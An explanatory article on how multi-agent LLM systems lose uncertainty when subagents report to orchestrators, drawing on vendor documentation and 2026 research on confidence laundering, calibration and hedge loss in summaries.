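# Loss of uncertainty when AI agents hand work to one another

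## Orchestrators, subagents and what passes between them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for a web search or a command, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model generates its next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. Everything the model has taken in so far is kept in its context, a working memory of limited size that developers measure in tokens (short pieces of words).

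Many systems now run several agents on one task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as multiple model instances with separate contexts, "coordinated through code". In the most common starting arrangement, an orchestrator plans and divides the work, subagents each do one part and report back, and the orchestrator assembles the parts into an answer for the human. By March 2026, this pattern was widely supported in coding agents, according to the software developer Willison (2026), who links to the documentation of several.

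A subagent often finds reasons to be less sure of its answer, such as an old source, a page that would not load, or ambiguous instructions. The person who asked for the work sees none of this directly. Whether they find out depends on what each agent includes in a few short messages to other agents.

### Why builders split the work

Orchestrators use subagents mainly because a model's context is limited. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details to its context, almost all irrelevant to the fault. The quality of a model's answers can fall as its context fills with such material. If a subagent does the lookup instead, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, makes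 the same argument about test logs and exploration notes, and recommends that subagents return summaries instead of raw output.

The compression is deliberate, because a subagent that sent everything to the orchestrator would defeat the purpose of having one. In the order example, the subagent leaves out about 95% of the text, so any doubt has to fit into the few dozen tokens that remain.

Builders have two further reasons to use subagents. Several subagents can work in parallel, which lets them cover more sources than one agent could hold in its context. Anthropic describes the gain as thoroughness more than speed, since the extra computation often makes the job slower. Subagents can also specialise. An agent with twenty or more tools struggles to choose the right one, and a reviewer and a brainstormer need instructions that would conflict in a single prompt.

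Multi-agent systems cost more to run than a single agent. Anthropic says they typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens on an equivalent task, because agents duplicate context, send each other coordination messages and summarise results for one another. That figure is only a rough guide, since Anthropic does not publish the tasks behind it and it dates from the period of Claude Opus 4.5, several model generations ago. Some teams Anthropic worked with found that a better prompt for one agent did just as well, which is one reason to use fewer agents.

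### One delegation, step by step

In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a food company asks an AI system to vet five packaging suppliers, and mentions in passing that the company cannot buy from anyone whose food-safety certificate has lapsed. The system's orchestrator gives each supplier to a separate subagent. The subagent checking the fourth supplier finds only one copy of the certificate, which expired eight months ago. The certifying body's online register fails to load, but a trade directory lists the supplier as certified. The manager receives a table in which the entry for the fourth supplier is "certified".

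How could that happen without any agent stating something it knew to be false? It helps to follow the messages.

The orchestrator begins by writing instructions for the subagent, called a brief. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers building agents on Claude, the orchestrator passes down only the text of the brief. The subagent also starts with its own standing instructions, its tools and usually the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's conversation with the human or the orchestrator's earlier search results. Suppose a manager mentions lapsed certificates to the orchestrator, but the brief reads only "check whether this supplier is certified". The subagent doesn't see the manager's remark, and nothing it receives indicates that the certificate's date matters.

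One exception is the fork, a kind of subagent in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that inherits the entire conversation so far. A fork would have received the manager's remark. Claude can now start forks on its own by default. OpenAI's agent toolkit has a similar feature called a "handoff", in which one agent transfers the conversation to another. According to OpenAI, the receiving agent gets the whole history by default. A hand-off in the broader sense, meaning any passing of work or results between agents, does not guarantee that the recipient gets the whole history.

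The subagent then works in its own context. It opens the expired certificate, tries the register, reads the directory and forms a view. The orchestrator sees none of these steps. When the subagent finishes, its report goes up, and in Anthropic's software "only its final message returns to the parent". (Agents may also leave files for each other. On OpenAI's platform for hosted agents, for instance, the orchestrator and its subagents share a filesystem when the developer supplies one.)

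The software attaches a few labels of its own. If a subagent hits its limit on turns, Claude Code marks the output as partial. If a server error cuts off a subagent that the orchestrator is waiting for, the orchestrator gets any text the subagent had already written, with a note that it did not finish. OpenAI's setup guide *Subagents* describes batch jobs in Codex, where a worker that exits without reporting leaves an error in its row of the results. These labels are useful, but they only cover runs that stopped early or produced nothing. A subagent that finished normally but was only half sure gets no label. The orchestrator learns about the expiry date only if the subagent included it in its last message.

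Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates system instructions. It can add a warning line or a backslash, but it never removes or rewords anything, so if a caveat is missing from a completed report, a model left it out.

Finally, the orchestrator reports to the human. Anthropic warns that the orchestrator may summarise a subagent's report, and advises developers who want the original words to ask for them. When Codex runs many agents, it waits for all the results it requested and returns one consolidated response. OpenAI's sample code for a code-review application shows the reader only the top agent's final answer.

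In the supplier case, the expiry date could have been lost in two places. The subagent may have reported "certified" and left out the date, or it may have reported the date and the orchestrator may have cut it to fit a table. The manager cannot tell which from the table, where a doubtful finding now looks the same as four solid ones (an effect called confidence laundering).

The evidence still exists. Claude Code keeps each subagent's trace, the log of everything it did, in a separate file for 30 days by default. The orchestrator can usually resume a finished subagent and question it, although two of the built-in types, which handle exploration and planning, allow no follow-up. OpenAI notes that its live event stream is not a full transcript, but developers can look up each subagent's history afterwards. A log therefore still records the expired certificate, but people will look for it only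 if they suspect a problem, and someone who reads "certified" has no reason to suspect one.

More layers of subagents mean more hand-offs. Claude Code by default lets subagents start other subagents, up to three layers below the main agent, so a doubt raised at the lowest layer must be passed on in three reports and then in the message to the human. Codex allows one layer by default. Information may also need to pass between subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which a security subagent finds an authentication flaw that affects an architecture subagent's work. The two can't communicate directly, so the orchestrator must notice the connection and pass on the finding. The company calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck and reports that critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several of these hand-offs. This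 is an observation from a company that builds these systems, and it gives no measurements.

Some newer designs no longer pass results through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes "dynamic workflows" in which a model writes a program that runs many agents and passes results between them automatically. One sample instruction for reviewing contracts tells the system to list a contract as "not covered" if an agent fails to read it, and to tell the user which ones were missed. The instruction is optional, so developers have to think to ask for a list of gaps.

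### What can go missing

The entry "certified" leaves out four different kinds of problem. The subagent cannot tell whether a newer certificate exists. The brief is ambiguous about whether an expired certificate would count. One of the subagent's steps failed because the register never loaded, and the directory conflicts with the lapsed certificate.

These problems need different fixes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on a core of 120 papers, starts from a standard division. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, which more information could in principle reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself. An agent that lacks a fact should look it up or defer to someone who knows. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what it meant, because more searching will not reveal whether the manager accepts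 expired certificates.

Agents add their own sources of uncertainty to this division. Tools fail or return stale or contradictory results, and the sensible response is to retry or check elsewhere. Early mistakes carry over into later steps. An agent that accepts another agent's confident claim also inherits whatever uncertainty lay behind it, often without knowing where that uncertainty came from. An orchestrator is in this position every time it reads a subagent's report.

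For this reason, a single confidence score makes a poor report even when it is accurate. If the subagent had written "certified, 60% confident", the orchestrator still could not tell whether to reload the register, search for a newer certificate or go back to the manager with a question. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that a method that combines missing knowledge and ambiguity into one number cannot by itself identify the right response. Reporting the failed step, by contrast, requires no estimate, because the error is in the trace and the subagent only has to mention that the register did not load.

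### Putting numbers on doubt

Most tools for measuring a model's uncertainty come from work on single-turn question answering, where one question gets one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Oh, Park and colleagues, observes that research still centres on this simpler setting. Three ideas from single-turn research also matter for agents.

A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, if $c$ is the confidence and $Y = 1$ means the answer is correct, then $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every value $p$ that the source uses. For example, a subagent that checks 100 certificates and reports 80% confidence each time is calibrated if 80 of its answers are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between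 confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If the overconfident subagent does another 100 checks at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its error over all 200 is (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. If 70% of a subagent's answers are right and it attaches "70% confident" to every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator cannot tell from the scores which suppliers to check again.

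An uncertainty estimator is any method that produces such a score. One kind reads the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. If the model gave "valid" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, the score is 0.9. Others examine the model's internal states, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or simply ask the model how sure it is. The last option is the easiest to fit into a written report, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. In their own tests on traces from four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

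Semantic entropy estimates a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. Comparing strings instead would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three different answers. In a simple version, with $p_i$ as the share of samples in group $i$, the score is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. If a model is asked the certificate question ten times and all ten answers mean "it is current", the score is 0. If seven mean "current" and three mean "expired", it is about 0.88, and an even split gives 1.

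A score of 0 means the model is consistent but not necessarily right, since a subagent that misreads the date the same way ten times also scores 0. Sampling an agent's entire run ten times also takes a lot of compute, and Lin and colleagues point out that deciding whether two actions are equivalent is much harder than deciding whether two sentences are.

Lin and colleagues also show that multiplying the confidence scores of each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of overall success. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Each step's score is the same in both cases, so the scores don't show how the steps depend on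 each other. If the subagents on all five suppliers relied on the same outdated trade directory, their errors would be linked too, and an orchestrator that had only their five confidence scores could not detect it.

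## How a finished answer hides the doubt behind it

People were handing over work without the doubts behind it long before software agents existed. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which one person draws conclusions from the evidence and the rest of the organisation receives only the conclusions. Their example was a large set of questionnaire answers that becomes a few statistical tables. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021), which applies the idea to banks and trading firms, quotes March and Simon's conclusion that someone who receives only the tables can do little to judge whether they are correct. That person can check that the figures agree with each other and with other reports, but otherwise has to trust the people who did the editing, guided by what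 they know of those people's biases.

The questionnaires could be shared, but sending the tables is more practical. Subagents are asked to return 50 tokens rather than 2,000 for the same reason. But an office worker may have read the same colleague's tables for years and learned which ones to distrust. A subagent usually starts with a fresh context, does one job and stops, so the orchestrator has little chance to learn which of its answers to distrust.

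Absorbing one uncertainty can also create another. Hansen and Borch draw on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people applying machine learning to trading, investment or risk. They argue that the models absorb doubt about the market but create doubt about the model, because even experts cannot fully explain how some models reach their predictions. Something similar happens when an orchestrator reads "certified". It no longer has to deal with expiry dates and web pages that fail to load, but it now has reason to question how the subagent got its answer, which it cannot learn from the word "certified".

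### Many possible outputs, one actual output

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of this loss. An agent may find several outputs plausible just before it commits to one. The paper represents the agent's state at that point as a probability distribution $\pi$ over the possible outputs, and the hand-off as a function $\Phi$ that turns the distribution into a single output, $y^* = \Phi(\pi)$. In the simplest case, $\Phi$ picks the most probable output.

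Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between three search queries, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. A confident agent might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, while an uncertain one might give them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both agents send $q_1$, so the search engine receives the same string from each. Shi and colleagues use the term "interface collapse" for cases like this, where different internal states produce the same output.

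The same thing happens in the supplier example if the three options are "certified", "not certified" and "cannot tell". A subagent that gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 writes "certified". So does one that gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, even though it assigns a 0.64 probability to another option being right.

Shi and colleagues suggest entropy as a rough measure of how much information the commitment removes. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but applied to the agent's own distribution. The confident agent's distribution has an entropy of about 0.33 bits. The wavering agent's has about 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. After either agent commits, only one output remains, so the entropy is 0. The wavering agent therefore loses nearly five times as much information in the hand-off, although the two outputs are identical.

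Confidence laundering adds false reassurance to the missing information, because a finished output tends to look reliable. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in database field looks validated. Shi and colleagues also distinguish a hand-off from ordinary communication because the receiving agent takes on responsibility for acting. That agent may run the query, build a plan on the answer or compare the answer with four others, and each step makes the original choice harder to see.

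In one of their illustrations, a user asks in which country the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer, who was born in Germany, and James Newton Howard, who was born in the United States, so the answer depends on which one the user meant. The agent passes on two short sentences, saying that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and that he was born in Germany. The next agent cannot tell from these that the search also found a second composer.

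In the mathematics, whether a hand-off must lose doubt depends on what counts as a possible output. A search query has no room for a caveat, and neither does a table cell that accepts only "yes" or "no". But a subagent's final message is ordinary text, so it can be "certified, but the register did not load". If $\Phi$ can select that sentence as an output, the doubt can reach the next agent. Shi and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent send its output together with a carrier of uncertainty, which can be as simple as a sentence.

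A caveat has to stay attached to the claim it qualifies. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a risk called structural flattening, in which an uncertainty value survives but loses its link to what it qualifies. Suppose a subagent reports on a supplier's certificate, prices and delivery times, and ends with "60% confident". The orchestrator receives the number but can't tell whether the doubt concerns the certificate or the delivery times.

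Another problem with treating a spread-out distribution as doubt is that the choice between the options may hardly matter. Three search queries with nearly equal probabilities might be three wordings of the same search, or the options might differ without changing the result. In another example from Shi and colleagues, the question is which is older, the university that the author of *The Great Gatsby* attended or the one where the inventor of the World Wide Web studied. The agent may hesitate over whether to compare Princeton with The Queen's College, Oxford, or with Oxford University as a whole. Princeton dates from 1746, and both the college and the university are centuries older, so the agent can drop this doubt without affecting the answer.

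Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety either, since a confident misreading also scores low. Entropy therefore measures how much hesitation disappears, but not how much of it the orchestrator needed. The doubts worth passing on are those that would change what the next agent does, like the one in the composer example but not the one in the university example.

### Guessing the doubt from the answer

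Shi and colleagues argue that an orchestrator cannot recover a subagent's uncertainty by judging the reliability of its answer afterwards, which they call re-estimation. Let $g$ be any method that takes the output alone and returns an uncertainty score. The confident agent and the wavering agent sent the same output, so $g$ must return the same score for both. A more capable model does not help, because the difference between the two cases is no longer in its input.

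At best, such a method is right on average. Suppose that confident and wavering subagents are equally common, and that their probabilities for "certified" match how often they are right. Then 65.5% of the "certified" entries are correct, halfway between 95% and 36%, and the best the orchestrator can do is give each of them a score of 65.5%.

This argument is conclusive for a single word, but orchestrators normally have more information, because they know the question and can often open the sources. An orchestrator that searches for the fourth supplier's certificate may find the expiry date itself. This repeats some of the subagent's work and takes time and tokens, but the orchestrator may end up better informed than the subagent was. Shi and colleagues accept that re-estimation is useful and often necessary. They object that it starts from the finished answer, so the orchestrator needs to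 notice a reason to doubt that answer before it will check for problems.

Different answers can also carry different clues about a model's uncertainty. Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They ran the model 20 times on each question, and each time it wrote a search query, read the results and gave an answer. They used the semantic entropy of those answers to label each question as high or low in uncertainty, then checked how well a predictor could recover that label from the final answer alone.

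The predictor did somewhat better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.618, which means that, given one high-uncertainty question and one low-uncertainty question, it would rank them correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A finished answer therefore contains a little information about the doubt behind it, perhaps because shaky answers tend to be vaguer or odder, though the experiment doesn't identify the reason. The predictor did better when the researchers added an explicit signal of uncertainty to the answer.

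The apparent difficulty of a question was even less useful for predicting the model's uncertainty. HotpotQA labels its questions as easy, medium or hard, and Shi and colleagues examined 200 of each. The model was highly uncertain on 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones. An orchestrator that checked only the tasks that looked hard would have gained almost nothing.

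That result may not carry over to the models that companies now use as orchestrators and subagents. Qwen-1.5B gave about eight different answers per 20 attempts in every group. Its answers were unstable on nearly every question, so difficulty had little room to make a difference. The researchers chose a small model because they expected a stronger one to be stable on many of the questions. With a strong model, the hard questions might stand out more.

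If an orchestrator can't reliably reconstruct the doubt behind an answer, the agent that produced the answer can report that doubt. Shi and colleagues found that adding an uncertainty signal reduced downstream overconfidence in every model they tested. They don't explain how they measured overconfidence, so the result is better evidence that the signal reduces it than of how much. The result also doesn't show whether the signal lowered confidence mainly in doubtful answers, as a useful signal must, or in all answers. An orchestrator that became more cautious about everything would also be less overconfident, but it would waste effort on solid answers.

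### What a lost doubt costs

Some invented penalties can show why the probabilities in the search-query example matter. Suppose the orchestrator can check any answer for a penalty of 1, and that a check finds and repairs any error. An unchecked error carries a penalty of 10. Suppose also that 0.95 and 0.36 are the true chances that a "certified" entry is right.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it without a check has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. A check is worthwhile when this loss is more than 1, which happens when $p$ is below 0.9. The expected loss is $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ for the confident subagent's answer and $10 \times 0.64 = 6.4$ for the wavering subagent's, so the orchestrator should accept the first answer and check the second.

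When the two kinds of answer are equally common, an orchestrator that can tell them apart has a loss of 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.75. One that can't tell them apart has an average loss of 1 if it checks everything and $(0.5 + 6.4)/2 = 3.45$ if it accepts everything.

An orchestrator that lost the signal but still understood that many of its answers were shaky would check them all, and its loss would be only 0.25 higher than a fully informed orchestrator's. Accepting clean answers without checking them adds another 2.45. In this example, being generally suspicious of finished answers would prevent most of the damage, even if no subagent ever reported a doubt.

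Being suspicious of answers in general helps less when fewer of them are shaky. The table gives the average cost per answer for three shares of wavering subagents, with all other numbers unchanged.

| Share of answers that are shaky | Accept everything | Check everything | Check only the shaky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 3.45 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

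When 10% of the answers are shaky, checking everything and accepting everything lead to about the same loss, and neither is good. Knowing which answers are shaky reduces the loss by 0.45 compared with the better of the two, nearly twice the reduction when half the answers are shaky. The reduction peaks when about 8.5% are shaky. This is uncomfortable for builders, because people get used to accepting answers from a system whose subagents are usually right. When 5% are shaky, an orchestrator that can't tell which ones they are does best by accepting everything, despite the occasional error.

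Real checks are also less reliable than the one in the example. If a check catches only half of the errors and the cases are equally common, the average loss is 2.35 for the informed orchestrator, 2.73 for the one that checks everything and 3.45 for the one that accepts everything. The order stays the same, but the loss is now high even for the orchestrator that knows where to look.

The most doubtful assumption is that the subagent's probabilities are accurate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

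How much this matters depends on the loss from checking an answer. Suppose a check means a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 10. An orchestrator that receives a confidence of 77% will still check, because 77% is below the threshold of 90%. The stated doubt is far too small, but it leads to the right action. If the loss from a check is 3, the threshold falls to 70%, and the orchestrator accepts the answer. It expects an average loss of 2.3, but with a true success rate of 22%, the average loss is 7.8. Passing the subagent's confidence to the orchestrator without distortion would not prevent this mistake, because the confidence was wrong from the start.

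Kaddour and colleagues also found that estimates made before a task separated successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the reviewers had more information. One possible explanation is that completed work looks persuasive even to a model whose job is to assess it. That would fit the idea of confidence laundering, but the finding doesn't prove it. Calibration was best when the prompt presented the assessment as a search for bugs, which suggests that an orchestrator should look for errors in a report before judging whether it is right.

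### Measuring uncertainty at both ends of a hand-off

The examples so far assume that the subagent has a doubt and leaves it out of its output. *Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures uncertainty on both sides of a hand-off. It introduces the term "vanishing uncertainty" to describe how an uncertainty signal weakens between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it.

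In the experiment, a subagent replies to a task and an orchestrator relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to each agent, using three open-weight models. The tasks involved recalling facts from training, estimating magnitudes, and using tools. The two agents' scores correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. If the message had carried doubt in a form the estimators could detect, the orchestrator would have tended to be unsure when the subagent was.

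The experiment does not show that the orchestrators were dropping the subagents' caveats, because typical uncertainty estimators each score one agent's own output. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three: the agent's stated confidence, the sequence probability of its text (adjusted for length), and prediction entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words.

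Suppose a subagent is split almost evenly between "the certificate is current" and "the certificate has expired", and writes "I am unsure whether the certificate is current". The orchestrator relays this as "The subagent is unsure whether the certificate is current". Because the orchestrator is nearly copying, almost every word has a high probability, so the sentence has high sequence probability and low prediction entropy. Its semantic entropy would be 0, since ten attempts at the relay would all have the same meaning. All three measures therefore indicate high confidence, even though the sentence accurately reports the subagent's doubt.

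They would also rate it as very sure if it had written "The certificate is current" with equal fluency. The same low score can therefore go to a relay that keeps the original doubt, a relay that drops it, and a relay of an answer that was solid to begin with. With the orchestrator's scores bunched near zero, there is little variation to correlate with anything, whether or not the wording kept the doubt.

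Stated confidence is a partial exception, because the result depends on the question. The orchestrator can reasonably say it is 99% sure that it relayed the message correctly, but if it took in the subagent's doubt, it should give a much lower number when asked whether the certificate is current. A weak correlation on the certificate question would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the orchestrator had read the doubt and ignored it.

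A strong correlation between the agents' scores would not prove good communication either. Two agents that run the same model and see the same question may well be unsure about the same things, even if neither tells the other about its doubts.

The control with fixed content supports the same conclusion, because the relayed content does not change and so changes in it cannot explain why the scores fail to move together. The experiment does establish that standard estimators applied to one agent miss risks that began in another, which is a narrower but still important finding. *Lost in Communication* also states its conclusion this way, although its title and the word "vanishing" suggest the stronger claim.

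Two other papers describe the same problem. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) separates intrinsic uncertainty, which arises within a single step, from extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from earlier decisions. It adds that the probabilities a model assigns to its words do not directly measure whether its answer is correct, even for a single step. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) notes that the usual methods of estimating uncertainty treat each output in isolation, so an agent working from faulty material can look confident and still be unreliable. It also argues that methods for tracking uncertainty through one agent's run do not transfer directly to hierarchies, where an agent may receive material from several others.

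Both papers therefore model the links between agents as well as the agents themselves. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring* represents decisions as nodes in a network and the dependences between them as connections. *PropUQ-MAS* keeps the ordinary score for each output, then uses the record of which agent used whose work to trace how errors could spread. In the supplier example, such a method could assign the table a higher risk because the subagent was uncertain about the certificate, even if the orchestrator showed no uncertainty when filling in the table.

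An orchestrator's confidence score is therefore a poor way for developers to detect lost doubt. If a product shows such a score beside the final table, the entry for the fourth supplier may well get the same high score as the others, because the orchestrator can easily write "certified" in a table when the report already says so. Finding out whether the orchestrator kept the subagent's caveat requires comparing what the two wrote.

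## What relaying and summarising do to caveats

Suppose the subagent in the supplier example reports to the orchestrator that the fourth supplier appears to be certified, but that the only certificate it found has expired and the register did not load. The orchestrator then has to restate this for the manager, a step called a relay. Researchers can measure how a relay changes the uncertainty expressed by comparing the original text with the restatement. Most of the texts they have used are medical notes, scientific findings and short articles, so applying the results to subagents' reports takes some inference.

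With one layer of subagents, a finding is restated only twice, in the subagent's report and in the orchestrator's answer. Experiments on a single summary are therefore closer to everyday use than experiments on long chains.

### What one summary removes

A clinician who takes over a hospital patient often works from a short summary. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three language models write such summaries of 1,200 clinical documents. The documents contained 9,184 medical findings paired with wording that showed how sure the writer was, such as "pulmonary embolism" with "cannot be excluded". The researchers sorted this wording into five levels, from firmly absent to worth checking, and then looked for each finding in the summary.

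A summary can leave out a finding, or keep it but change how certain it sounds. The table covers both, for a plain request and for one that also told the model to preserve uncertain statements and add nothing of its own. The last column is the product of the "kept" and "unchanged" rates, which is the share of all the original pairs where the summary kept the finding without changing its certainty.

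| Model and instruction | Findings kept | Certainty unchanged, if kept | Made definite, if kept | Finding and certainty both intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, preserve doubt | 68% | 63% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preserve doubt | 62% | 63% | 24% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
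| gpt-oss-120b, preserve doubt | 59% | 56% | 29% | 33% |

With the plain request, the models kept fewer than one pair in four intact. Some omissions are harmless, because a short summary has to leave something out. Keeping a finding but stating it as definite is harder to justify, since "possible" adds only one word. The models added doubt to only about 2% of the findings they kept.

These percentages are approximate because Du and colleagues used simple rules to pick out the pairs, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct. The table also does not show what happens to doubt alone, because about a third of the pairs are firm negatives such as "no pneumonia".

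The models could usually recognise a hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain. When asked which of the five levels a short passage expressed, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 78% of the time, but it preserved the level in only 46% of the findings it kept in a plain summary. Du and colleagues suggest that the models favour brevity and fluency over preserving uncertainty. The improvement from the extra instruction fits that explanation, although even with it the models changed the certainty of more than a third of the findings they kept.

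*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps test whether the pressure to be brief is enough to explain the loss, because it removed most of that pressure by having models reword single sentences. The sentences were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its verdicts matched the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater did. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, though, so the percentage of sentences found to change in certainty depends partly on how small a shift one counts.

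When five models paraphrased scientific sentences, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models rewrote the same findings as newspaper copy, the highest rate rose to 75%. They changed the certainty of fewer radiology sentences, 24% to 38% in paraphrase. Length explained only part of the effect, so a relay can change how certain a finding sounds even when it has room to keep the caveats.

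In the newspaper task, the larger models still changed the certainty of about half the sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56%, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than the smallest version in its family.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The imbalance was greater when they worked on whole scientific abstracts, where only 15% to 25% of individual claims changed but increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. The result for abstracts is more tentative, because Belem and colleagues have not yet checked their method for matching claims across long texts against human judgments.

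### Caveats that contain no hedge

A summary can also lose a limit that the original never expressed as a hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial which found that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. It omitted the 26 weeks and the placebo, and presented the result of one trial as a general truth about the drug.

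Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three such changes. A result about particular participants could become a statement about a whole category of people, a past-tense result could shift to the present tense, and a description could become a recommendation. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were abstracts in 4,300 cases and full articles in 600.

Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the originals, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 of the medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts were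 writing for other specialists, so the gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office.

The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. This type of error still matters for agents because it is easy to overlook. A subagent might report that "the two delivery records I opened were on time", and the orchestrator might write "deliveries are on time". Checking for dropped hedges would not catch this, because the subagent's report contained none. The manager would no longer know that the claim rests on two records.

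How developers ask for care also matters. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, whereas Du and colleagues got better results by asking models to preserve uncertain statements. One possible reason is that Du and colleagues specified what to keep. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show that the wording caused the difference.

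The evidence on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is also inconsistent. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broadened conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. In Belem and colleagues' tests, the same setting increased shifts in certainty, mostly upwards, so developers cannot count on a low temperature to protect caveats.

### From one relay to a hundred

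Systems with more layers of agents restate information more times, up to four at Claude Code's default limit. Belem and colleagues covered that range by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times.

Nearly all the change in scientific sentences came in the first paraphrase, but radiology sentences kept changing in later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, which may have left more for later paraphrases to weaken. The scientific result is the bigger practical problem for an orchestrator, because removing extra layers would not have helped much.

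In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran far longer chains, each with 100 relays, and repeated the process 100 times for every starting text. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a text with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Each message then went to a fresh copy of the model, which received the same instruction and had no memory of the earlier steps.

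The first study tracked 26 items, including names, dates, sums of money, quotations and hedges, in an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 items (34%) survived to the end. Most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, and the article shrank to about 50 words.

The name of the city survived in every chain, but quotations, percentages and people's claims mostly disappeared within three relays. Only half of the hedges survived a single relay. This is the study's most directly relevant finding for ordinary systems, since even the shallowest has at least one relay.

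Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the result as certainty inflation, in which a claim is kept but its qualification is lost. The source article gives only weak support for this, because it contained just two hedges and its claims disappeared as fast as the hedges did. One hedge was a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase. A message that omits this warning loses a caveat but doesn't present a guess as a fact. Du and colleagues counted omitted findings separately from those restated with more certainty, so they provide better evidence that both happen.

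### When sure and unsure sound the same

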